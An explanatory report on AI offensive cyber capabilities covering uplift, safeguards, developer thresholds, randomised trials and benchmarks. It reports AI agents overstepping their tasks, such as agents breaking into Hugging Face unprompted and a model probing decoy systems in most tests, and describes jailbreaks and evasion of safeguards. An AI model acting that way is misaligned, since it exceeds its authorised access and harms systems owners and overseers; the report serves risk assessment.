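# Offensive cyber capabilities of advanced AI and the unanticipated social harms they may cause

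## Cyberattacks, AI agents and the harms in question

A cyberattack is a malicious attempt to get into a computer, network or device, usually to steal or destroy information or to stop a service from working. For decades, people did the skilled part of this work. AI systems can now do much of it. They find weak points in software, write code that exploits them and, in some cases, continue an intrusion with little human direction. Researchers call this an offensive cyber capability. The damage can spread well beyond the machines under attack because hospitals, banks and transport all depend on computers. Some of the damage may be something that neither the attacker, the software maker nor the AI developer anticipated.

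### The stages of an attack

Security specialists divide a cyberattack into stages, though they differ on where to divide it. Highland Council's *What you can do to combat cyber attacks*, a leaflet for organisations, lists survey, delivery, breach and affect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe a similar chain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a survey of research on advanced AI. Usually the attacker first finds a target and learns what the organisation runs and where it is weak. The attacker then gets in, either through a flaw in software or by tricking someone who already has access, and moves through the network towards the machines or data that matter. Finally, the attacker does the damage, which may mean copying the data, locking it until the owner pays a ransom, or shutting a system down.

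Attackers may break into one organisation to reach another. Many firms pay an outside company to run their computers and give it privileged access to their networks. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Introduction to the Cyber Threat Environment* (2022), attackers exploit that trust to reach their real targets indirectly. A single break-in at such a company can therefore give them access to many of its clients.

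The stages also matter for judging what AI can do, because a system that is skilled at one stage may still be unable to carry out a whole attack. Most of the tests that Bengio and colleagues surveyed at the start of 2026 measured isolated skills. In long sequences of steps, the AI systems of that time often ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and failed to recover from simple errors.

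### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The technical way into a system is through a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its set-up that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. In its guide to common cyber attacks, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sorts vulnerabilities into flaws, features and user error. The weak point may therefore be a programmer's mistake, a legitimate function that someone uses for another purpose, or a careless choice by whoever runs the system.

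Many companies may build the same database program into their own products. A mistake in how that program handles memory can let an attacker take control of a computer, and it may go unnoticed for years. Bengio and colleagues report that Google used an AI agent named Big Sleep to find a critical flaw of this type in a database engine with many real-world users.

A well-meaning person who finds a vulnerability tells the software's maker, while an attacker keeps it secret and writes an exploit, which is code or a procedure that uses the vulnerability. Specialists call a vulnerability a zero-day as long as the maker does not know about it, because the maker has had zero days to repair it. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability.

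A patch protects only the computers on which someone installs it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that attackers still use flaws that have been public for a long time because so many systems remain unpatched. Disclosing a flaw can even help attackers by showing them where to look. Bengio and colleagues cite AI companies' findings that groups with ties to governments have used AI systems to analyse vulnerabilities after their disclosure. Once a flaw is announced, owners are therefore racing to install the patch before attackers write an exploit.

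Many of these races now run at once. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, as saying that large technology companies fix hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update. The volunteers and companies behind the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand in one month. Horne credits AI with speeding up both the finding and the fixing of vulnerabilities, but everyone who runs the software still has to install the fixes.

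### Models, agents and what surrounds them

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from data how to turn an input into an output. A language model, the type most relevant to this report, takes in text and produces text. It cannot access a network by itself.

An AI model can act through a scaffold, the software around it that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The scaffold supplies the model with a goal and a list of tools, such as a command line or a web browser. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model uses that result to write the next command. A model that takes many steps towards a goal in this way is called an AI agent. *A new frontier in artificial intelligence*, from New Zealand's NCSC, gives the example of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic says the model can find zero-days in code and turn them into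 working exploits on its own.

The loop cannot run forever, because each turn uses computing power. Models read and write in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. An agent's token budget is the number of tokens it may use on a task. A larger budget lets the agent take more steps and start again more times after failing. This is one form of what Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling, in which the same model solves harder problems when it has more computing power.

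Examining a model alone is therefore not enough to determine what it can do. Bengio and colleagues mention models that reportedly showed greater cyber capabilities when outside researchers used their own scaffolds than they had in tests before release. A claim that a model cannot do something applies only to the scaffold and budget used in testing, and a patient attacker may have a better scaffold or a bigger budget than the tester had.

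Developers try to limit misuse with safeguards, which are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Some are built into the model, such as training it to refuse. Others are separate from the model, such as filters that screen for requests to write malicious code, or checks on who holds an account. A request to find the flaws in a program looks much the same whether it comes from the program's owner or from an intruder. Strict safeguards therefore hinder defenders too, which is why some developers offer certain products only to organisations they have vetted.

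Safeguards of this kind also assume that the developer runs the model. Anyone can download, run and change an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training that determine its output. Someone who runs such a model on a private machine has no account for the developer to close and no filter to get past. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributes the falling cost of attacks largely to the combination of easily available hacking scaffolds, which their makers designed for authorised security testing, and access to models, either cheap and capable open ones or closed ones through illegal resellers.

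### Who attacks, and what they want

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sorts attackers by motive. States want a geopolitical advantage. They spy on governments and companies and break into critical systems so they can disrupt them later, and some also steal money. Criminals mostly want money, and they range from individuals to organised groups with planning and support staff. A market in ready-made tools and services has let less skilled criminals run more complex campaigns. Hobbyists, whom the Centre calls thrill-seekers, attack for personal satisfaction, and hacktivists want to serve a cause. Both tend to use widely available tools that take little skill, and the effects seldom last, although hacktivists have at times caused physical and financial damage. Other attackers include terrorist groups and insiders who have a grievance and legitimate access.

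In this picture, skill and resources largely determine what attackers can do, so a technology that makes skill easier to obtain could matter most for the least skilled attackers. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of its annual review, the NCSC considers AI unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but "highly likely" to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In January 2024, the NCSC had judged that attackers of every type, skilled and less skilled, were already using AI to some degree.

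However, an attacker's motives are a poor guide to the consequences. A criminal who locks a hospital's computers for ransom does not set out to delay patients' operations, but the hospital then postpones them. The Canadian list, which dates from 2022, also omits attacks that nobody ordered. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real computer systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

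### How the worry arose

Researchers were concerned about attackers using AI before the systems that now justify that concern existed. In February 2017, when the field's best-known achievements were in image recognition and board games, researchers met at a workshop in Oxford to consider what criminals, terrorists and governments might do with AI over the next five years or so. In the resulting forecast, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected three changes unless defences improved.

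*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) predicted that AI would expand existing threats. Its main example was spear phishing, in which a fraudster writes a deceptive message for one particular person. Spear phishing works better than mass mailing, but someone has to research the victim and write a plausible message. If software did that work, more people could carry out such attacks, more often, and against victims who had not been worth the effort before.

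Brundage and colleagues expected new threats to appear, because AI can do things that people cannot, such as convincingly imitate a stranger's voice, and because the AI systems that defenders adopt have weaknesses of their own. Automation would also ease the choice attackers had always faced between reaching many victims and attacking a few well. The typical attack would therefore become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

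The forecast of expansion has held up best so far for attacks on computers. In the autumn of 2026, the NCSC saw attackers use AI to exploit weaknesses that were not new. Brundage and colleagues also recognised that a program that searches software for vulnerabilities can help both attackers and defenders, and they left open which side would benefit more in the long run.

In one fictional scenario, AI tools for finding bugs first make large companies safer. A year or two later, criminal gangs use the same tools to infect hundreds of millions of older phones and household devices, and force tens of millions of people to pay 300 euros each. Software makers release countermeasures that stop the epidemic but wreck millions more devices. Together, the attack and the countermeasures disable heating and lighting systems around the world, which nobody intended, including the gangs, who wanted the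 ransoms.

By 2023 the worry had shifted from the people who might misuse AI to the models themselves. Developers were training general-purpose models and finding out only afterwards what the models could do. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), five of whom had also worked on the 2018 forecast, concluded that a developer could produce a model with dangerous skills without meaning to, and so would have to test for them. They proposed testing both a model's capabilities and its propensity to use them for harm. Cyber-offence, the first of nine dangerous capabilities in their table, covered discovering vulnerabilities, writing exploits, making good decisions once inside a network, evading detection, and inserting subtle bugs into code while serving as a programmer's assistant.

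"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) proposes, as a rule of thumb, that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming someone misused it or it pursued its own aims. Extreme harm means, for example, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The paper recommends that testing begin before a large training run and continue after release, because no developer can fully foresee what users will do with a model.

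Events have overtaken both papers, one a forecast and the other a proposal. They have also overtaken, in part, the judgement of Bengio and colleagues in February 2026 that nobody had yet reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish. As of December 2026, the NCSC has observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. On 1 December it followed this with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). By then, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), two models had solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute.

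### Three open questions

Attackers now undoubtedly use AI, but they might have done much of the same without it. Bengio and colleagues could not say in February whether AI had made attacks more frequent or more severe overall, partly because better detection also raises the number of attacks recorded.

The early papers offer little help in identifying harms that nobody planned. Brundage and colleagues excluded the "second- or third-order effects" of AI in society from their analysis. Shevlane and colleagues set aside structural risks, which depend especially heavily on how a system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. For example, testing a model will not show how many clinics depend on one software supplier.

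This report treats these harms apart from deepfakes (AI-made recordings of things that people never said or did), breaches of privacy and disputes over copyright, as earlier work has done. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues put manipulated video and the invasion of privacy under "political security", and hacking under "digital security". Shevlane and colleagues presented their tests as an addition to existing ones for problems such as bias and the recitation of copyrighted text, and Bengio and colleagues dropped privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition of their survey. Yet an imitated voice can persuade an employee to let an intruder in, and many intrusions end with the theft of personal records or trade secrets, so precedent alone does not justify the separation.

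## Capability, uplift and propensity: what exactly is dangerous

People who call an AI model dangerous may mean that it can carry out an attack, that it makes a particular attacker better, that it may attack without being asked, or that serious harm is likely. One of these claims can be true while another is false, and different evidence bears on each. For example, a test of what a model can do does not show whether attackers needed it.

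Risk combines the probability of a harm with its size. Capability is what a system can do when someone tries to make it succeed. Uplift is how much better an attacker does with the system than with other available means, such as a search engine or ready-made hacking tools. Propensity is how likely the system is to use a capability without being asked. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target it.

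Uplift is measured against a baseline of what the attacker could do without AI. If an attacker succeeds with probability p₁ using AI and p₀ without it, the uplift is p₁ − p₀. A model that writes a working exploit every time gives no uplift to someone who could have downloaded the same exploit. AI can also provide uplift by saving time or money, which lets the attacker make more attempts even if each one is no more likely to succeed.

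For deliberate attacks, a rough estimate of the yearly harm is:

number of attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × average harm per success

AI can raise any of these factors. Suppose that 1,000 people each try ten attacks a year and succeed in 1% of them, which makes 100 successful attacks. If an AI tool lets another 9,000 people do the same, the total rises to 1,000, even though the success rate is still 1%. The last factor is the hardest to estimate, because one success in a thousand may hit a supplier that many hospitals share, and could account for most of the harm.

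The formula does not work for a system that attacks without being asked to, because there is no human attacker to count. The harm depends instead on how often people run the system, how often it goes beyond its task, and what it can reach when it does.

### Where the notions come apart

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, if it has the right tools and access. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (The National CIO Review, *OpenAI’s Astra Model Reaches ‘Critical’ Cybersecurity Level*). A casual attacker may therefore get less help from Astra than from Sol, although Astra is the stronger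 model.

A persistent attacker has a better chance of success. If every attempt had the same independent 8.5% chance of getting through, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may close the account after the first few. Still, a high refusal rate does not mean an equally large reduction in risk.

Astra seems to have a lower propensity to misbehave than GPT-5.6 Sol, although it is more capable. In tests without the finished product's safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into decoy systems in 56% of cases, while Astra stayed within its assigned task. This is encouraging, but decoys can only reveal misbehaviour in situations the testers thought to set up.

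Small open-weight models present the opposite case. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) used a 1.2-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. By itself it could not trigger any of the nine flaws they had planted in a test program, so few attackers would gain much from it alone. But nobody can recall such a model, and anyone can build better tools around it. A small uplift might also add up across many users. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report by an industry body of AI developers, does not settle how to weigh that cumulative effect against a large uplift for a single attacker.

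The evidence conflicts on how much experts gain from AI. The security company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 human-only teams in a hacking competition. According to Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers*, the AI teams' advantage in solving challenges was 3.2-fold across all participants but only 1.69-fold among the top 5%, and the best human team beat the best AI team. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports nearly the opposite from the same competition, with sizeable gains for experienced teams and weaker results for less skilled ones. Teams that brought AI agents may have differed from the others in skill or effort, so neither account shows how much of the difference was due to AI. Even a small uplift for experts could matter a great deal, because a group that can already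 break into a power company may do more harm with a slight improvement than a novice does with a large one.

A fourth case is a bug-finder used by the people who maintain the software. The ability to find bugs is dual-use, meaning that it serves both defence and attack.

Dual use became a practical problem in June 2026, when a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. Riegler and colleagues write that Anthropic believed the directive was prompted by a jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking a model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic responded that the flaws were relatively simple and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government lifted the directive on 30 June, after its own researchers had tested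 the safeguards. Much of the disagreement was about uplift. The model had found flaws, but there was no agreed way to measure how much this added to what attackers could already get elsewhere.

### Model, scaffold and budget

The small model triggered none of the nine flaws on its own, but Riegler and colleagues also ran it inside a scaffold that included conventional tools for scanning code and testing programs, along with test inputs they had prepared by hand. The combined system found all nine flaws in about four minutes. Most of the capability evidently came from the scaffold. The only find credited to the model duplicated one that another component had made, and without the handmade parts, the model pointed to two of the nine flawed lines and identified the type of flaw correctly only once.

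The perfect score means little by itself, because the researchers had revised their scaffold through five versions against the same nine flaws, and an early version reached 100% only by reading the answers from comments in the code. The gap between the two set-ups is more informative because both used the same model and target. The researchers did not try larger models, so it is unclear whether a stronger one would have needed the scaffold.

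Scaffolds seem to matter for stronger models too. Riegler and colleagues cite a comparison on 89 command-line tasks in which the same model scored from about 20% to 80%, depending on the scaffold. These were general tasks rather than attacks, but an attacker's agent also works through a command line.

A larger token budget also improves an AI's results, and an attacker needs no skill to buy one. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results in simulated attacks by up to 59%. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a similar result for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex. The model had an even chance of completing tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours when given 2 million tokens,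 and 10.5 hours when given 10 million.

One can therefore write the chance of completing an attack as p(model, scaffold, budget). Riegler and colleagues regard a developer's result as a lower bound because it covers only the scaffolds and budgets the developer tried. They want developers to publish the test conditions with the result. They also want anyone who assembles a scaffold and reports or relies on its results to be responsible for assessing the complete system.

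They concede that this reasoning partly supports the policy they criticise. If a developer cannot know what others will get out of its model, restricting access is a sensible precaution. They reply that restricting one model does little to limit scaffolds built around open-weight models. That seems right, although building a good scaffold also takes expertise, which many would-be attackers lack.

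Testers can also overstate danger, as another experiment by Riegler and colleagues illustrates. Five copies of the small model tried to jailbreak two larger ones, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They made 225 attempts on each target to obtain instructions for making explosives, a template for a deceptive email or help breaking into a computer. GPT-4o then judged Claude's answers, and Claude judged GPT-4o's.

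The automated judge rated 40% of the attempts on Claude as successful, but one of the researchers read all 90 of these answers and found no actionable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the judge's figure was 60.9% and the researcher's was 45.8%. The judge scored how fully a model complied with the request, and it often gave high scores to refusals that followed the requested format. A buyer who used the judge's scores to reject every model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have rejected both models and missed the large difference between them.

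The figure of zero depends on the strict definition of harm used by one person, who judged each answer once and kept no record of the individual decisions. When the researchers had three other automated judges apply a published scoring guide, the judges rated between 1.9% and 11.6% of Claude's answers as harmful, still far below GPT-4o's results. Both models are now outdated, and the experiment tested whether they would give harmful answers, not whether they could carry out an attack. The gap between the judge's ratings and the reader's is the more lasting finding, because many evaluations still rely on automated judges.

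### What different kinds of evidence can show

In *The PPOu Framework* (2024), Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI divide the assessment of malicious use into three stages: plausibility, performance and observed use.

Plausibility is whether a system can do the harmful task at all. Testers usually assess this by red-teaming, or acting as an adversary, which they can do quickly and before a model's release. One success is enough to show that the task is possible, but even many failures don't rule it out. Goldstein and Sastry suggest adding a safety margin by treating a near miss as plausible if later improvements could turn it into a success.

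Performance covers how well, how reliably and how cheaply the system does the task, and whether it beats the alternatives. Goldstein and Sastry show why this comparison matters with a 2023 exercise in which students got a chatbot to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens. The result drew policymakers' attention, but the exercise had not compared the chatbot with an ordinary web search, and later studies that measured uplift had less clear-cut results. In hacking, the right comparison depends on the concern. A tester might compare an AI bug-finder with existing bug-finding software, but compare an autonomous attacker with human experts.

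These experiments can measure uplift only for the people and tasks they include. The most informative ones would be unethical because they would involve giving a criminal gang a new model and measuring the damage the gang did with it.

Observed use is what attackers actually do with a system. AI companies can monitor their customers, journalists and other investigators can look for traces of AI in attacks, and researchers can compile databases of incidents. Only this stage gives direct evidence about which attackers use a system, for what and how often, and that evidence sometimes contradicts experts' predictions. In the 1980s, US government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviet Union break into American networks. According to Goldstein and Sastry, the threat that emerged instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police.

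But attackers try to avoid detection, and the attacks that go undetected probably differ from those that investigators find. Collecting more detectable cases can even make this bias worse. Past use is also a poor guide to how a new model will be used, since people who had no use for the old one may start using its successor.

All three stages start with a particular system and a particular misuse that someone has thought of. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their method cannot reduce uncertainty about a misuse nobody has considered, and that they deal mainly with people using AI rather than agents acting on their own. Both gaps matter for unanticipated harm. A model could pass every test on a developer's list and still cause damage in a way the list did not cover.

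### RAND's trial and its retest

In hacking, the performance stage now includes a randomised trial, which Britain's AI Security Institute commissioned from the research organisation RAND to measure how much AI helps non-expert attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with access to AI tools. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

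The challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Three were attack chains, in which participants had to complete every step in a sequence. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the harder chains, with or without AI.

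Most of the uplift estimates for completing a chain were statistically insignificant, meaning that chance could plausibly explain them. This doesn't show that AI made no difference. If a trial had 40 novices with AI and 40 without, and about half of each group would succeed anyway, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 20 percentage points in either direction. A trial with 157 people across several skill levels would probably detect only a large effect. On the harder chains, nearly everyone in both groups failed, which left little to compare.

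Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and they think AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to continue, more than it improved their work throughout. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times as fast with AI and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. These differences were again not statistically significant. They are also hard to interpret, because they exclude everyone who failed, and AI may have changed who finished.

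Half of the participants with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the models together with their safeguards. Someone with an equally capable open-weight model, or with practice at getting round refusals, might have gained more.

Within months, RAND got a very different result. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running the publicly available models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, and the computing cost less than $20 in total. The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful hacking knowledge, and a person stepped in only when a process got stuck.

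Both results can be true because RAND changed several things between them, including the models and the scaffold. The models were newer, and models were improving quickly. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) gives OpenAI's own scores on a set of hacking challenges, which rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. Participants in the trial used the models as chatbots, so they had to understand the advice, carry it out and work out what had gone wrong. An agent runs the commands and reads the error messages itself, so a weak human operator limits it much less. Because RAND changed the model and the scaffold together, we can't tell from these results how much each contributed.

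RAND's trial measured uplift, but its retest measured capability because it involved no new group of novices. Sperisen and colleagues infer that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same, which seems plausible given how simple their instructions were. If they are right, uplift on the harder chains rose from almost nothing to nearly the maximum possible in less than a year. A new trial with novices using agents would test this directly.

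In the retest, one agent used progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved it time and money. Outside the laboratory, an organisation that has only partly cleaned up after one intrusion may therefore be an easy target for the next agent, and investigators may find it harder to tell the two attackers apart.

RAND's challenges had no defenders who could notice an intruder, disconnect a machine or change a password, so a clumsy attack that would set off alarms in a bank could succeed. Defenders also have AI, and a test of attack alone does not measure how much it helps them. Sperisen and colleagues want future evaluations to include active defenders, although these would cost far more and the results would depend on how good the defenders were. Even then, researchers would not learn how many of the people able to attack would choose to do so.

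### How developers set their thresholds

AI companies have to decide what to do with a model before such evidence is complete. Many have adopted safety frameworks, policies that set out in advance which capabilities call for stronger safeguards. The point at which a model needs those safeguards is called a threshold. The wording below for Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta comes from the Frontier Model Forum and dates from January 2026. OpenAI's wording comes from its statement of 7 August 2026, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*.

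| Developer and level | What a model must do to reach it | Main notion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Critical | Find and build "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in many well-protected critical systems with no human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal | Capability |
| Google DeepMind, Cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Uplift and risk |
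| Amazon | Give "material uplift", beyond public research and tools, that lets a moderately skilled person find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation | Uplift |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Break into a company-sized network that follows best security practice, from start to finish and automatically | Capability, defined by its outcome |

The notion a company chooses affects what it has to measure. OpenAI can test its Critical level by running a model against hard targets. Amazon also needs to know what a moderately skilled person could do without the model, and Google DeepMind has to estimate the resulting harm, which is much harder. None of these four thresholds depends on whether a model attacks without being asked.

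OpenAI deals with propensity through its safeguards instead. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), it designed some of Astra's additional safety work to stop malicious users and some to stop the model from taking unauthorised actions on its own. These aims call for different measures. Checking customers' identities can help stop criminals with paid accounts, and isolating the test environment can help contain an agent, but neither measure addresses both risks.

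A model that crosses a capability threshold can still be released. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before deployment for a model at the High level, the lower of its two main levels, and also during development for a model at the Critical level. When OpenAI found in August that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, it paused whatever internal work with the model did not yet meet stricter security requirements. *Path to Astra* (2026) states that by 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. OpenAI released the model broadly two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced cyber features.

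OpenAI therefore applied safeguards in response to the model's capability, and based its release decision on its judgement of the remaining risk. This is a reasonable way to treat a dual-use technology, since defenders want the same model. But it relies heavily on tests of refusals and monitoring, which are easy to get wrong, as the experiment with the automated judges suggests.

The thresholds are also weak because their wording is vague. Several depend on uplift that is "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer still has to decide what those words mean. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High level is vague and depends on a model "automating" attacks, although AI might make human attackers far more effective before it automates anything. According to Riegler and colleagues, Anthropic has drafted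 a scale for jailbreaks that would address part of the problem. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result in a reasonable time, in a comparable scaffold and without extra expert help. This rule would at least have given the two sides in June a common baseline for their argument.

Most frameworks also focus on low-skilled attackers and contain little about well-resourced expert groups, which the Frontier Model Forum recognises may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft's Critical level is an exception, because it covers help that lets a well-resourced expert carry out new and effective attacks on hardened targets. OpenAI's thresholds may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that in August, after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI's first warning about Astra, the company announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness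 Framework.

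## Simulated attacks: what AI systems achieve in tests

Testers measure how well an AI agent can attack computers by having it attack systems they built or set aside for the purpose. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to break into a small, isolated system and retrieve a hidden string of characters called the flag. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models to compare their scores. A cyber range is a simulated network that testers use to see whether an agent can link many steps into one attack. The best models of late 2026 solve nearly all of the older tasks and can take over an undefended simulated network from start to finish. They still fail most challenges in which they must attack real products with no planted flaw.

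### The newest results

The most detailed recent results, from September 2026, are for GPT-6 Astra. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using scores from OpenAI's launch announcement (*GPT-6 Astra*) and from *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models for their developers.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|---|
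| ExploitBench | Write exploits for 41 known flaws in a browser component | 78.5% | 100% | OpenAI |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 | Do the same for 20 recently disclosed flaws | 5.5% | 39% | OpenAI |
| ExploitGym | Write exploits for 869 known flaws in many programs | 30.3% | 42.4% | OpenAI |
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without their source code | 55.9% | 88% | OpenAI |
| FrontierCyber | Reach a security goal on real software or hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 | Irregular |
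| CyScenarioBench | Carry out long attacks with many stages | 27% | 59% | Irregular |

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench is less impressive than it looks, because the model may have remembered some of the answers. The benchmark uses published flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra failed in one task to exploit the flaw it was working on, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to take control of the program. This still counted as a success.

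OpenAI therefore built the second version from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39% on it and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. The fall from 100% to 39% may exaggerate how much memory helped, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and combines five attempts, whereas OpenAI reports the newer results as how often a model took complete control. The gap between the two models, 39% against 5.5%, is better evidence of real progress.

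ExploitGym is stricter because it gives no partial credit and uses a second AI system to check that the model used the intended flaw. OpenAI's comparison also lists Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's model from the same month, at 30.4%, about level with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, have the strongest cyber capabilities of any model the company had released by then.

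FrontierCyber is closer to what an attacker faces. Irregular gives the model a current product, with no planted flaw, and a goal such as reading data it should not be able to read. Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular had predicted would be easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, so human predictions are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge is for a model. Neither Astra nor Sol solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier. Irregular estimated that, across its tests, each success cost about a third as much with Astra as with Sol, assuming the same price per token.

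Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target (one with all its protections in place), but OpenAI's own experts did. They gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser, some common research tools and a goal, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working exploit for a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. After another 12 hours, it had one for the official release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

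OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", and they gave Astra different resources. In OpenAI's tests, Astra had web access and could divide the work among up to 64 subordinate agents, while Irregular ran its tests without the public internet. Astra's failures in Irregular's tests therefore do not show that hardened targets are safe from it when it has more resources.

### Measuring capability in hours

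A score of 42% on one benchmark cannot be compared directly with 59% on another, and neither shows how fast models are improving. Many researchers therefore convert scores into a time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert.

Testers first collect tasks of very different lengths and time human experts on them. They then run a model on each task several times and record how often it succeeds. Models usually succeed less often on longer tasks, so the testers can fit a falling curve to the results. A common choice is the logistic curve, which one can write as:

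p(L) = 1 / (1 + (L / H₅₀)^b)

Here L is the time an expert needs for the task, p(L) is the model's chance of success, and b sets how steeply that chance falls as L grows. H₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the value of L at which the formula gives one half. The 80% horizon is shorter. If b is 1, it is a quarter of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 50% chance at two-hour tasks would have an 80% chance at 30-minute tasks.

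The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model might need two minutes or an hour. The estimate holds only for tasks like the ones in the test, because models find some tasks hard that people do quickly, and some easy that take people a long time.

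If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, its length after t months is:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

H₀ is the starting horizon, and d is the doubling time in months. If H₀ is 16 minutes, a doubling time of 8 months gives a horizon of 16 × 2^(12/8), or about 45 minutes, after one year. A doubling time of 4.7 months gives about 94 minutes. After two years the horizons are about two hours and nine hours respectively, so a modest error in d soon leads to a large error in the forecast.

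AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026, based on models released since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI could not tell whether this was a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

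The 4.7-month figure does not depend on any single model. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI left out one model at a time. The estimates for the strongest models are much less certain, because they rest on six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. When a model almost never fails, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 80% could lie almost anywhere beyond the longest task, which was 12 hours, and an even stronger model would get much the same score.

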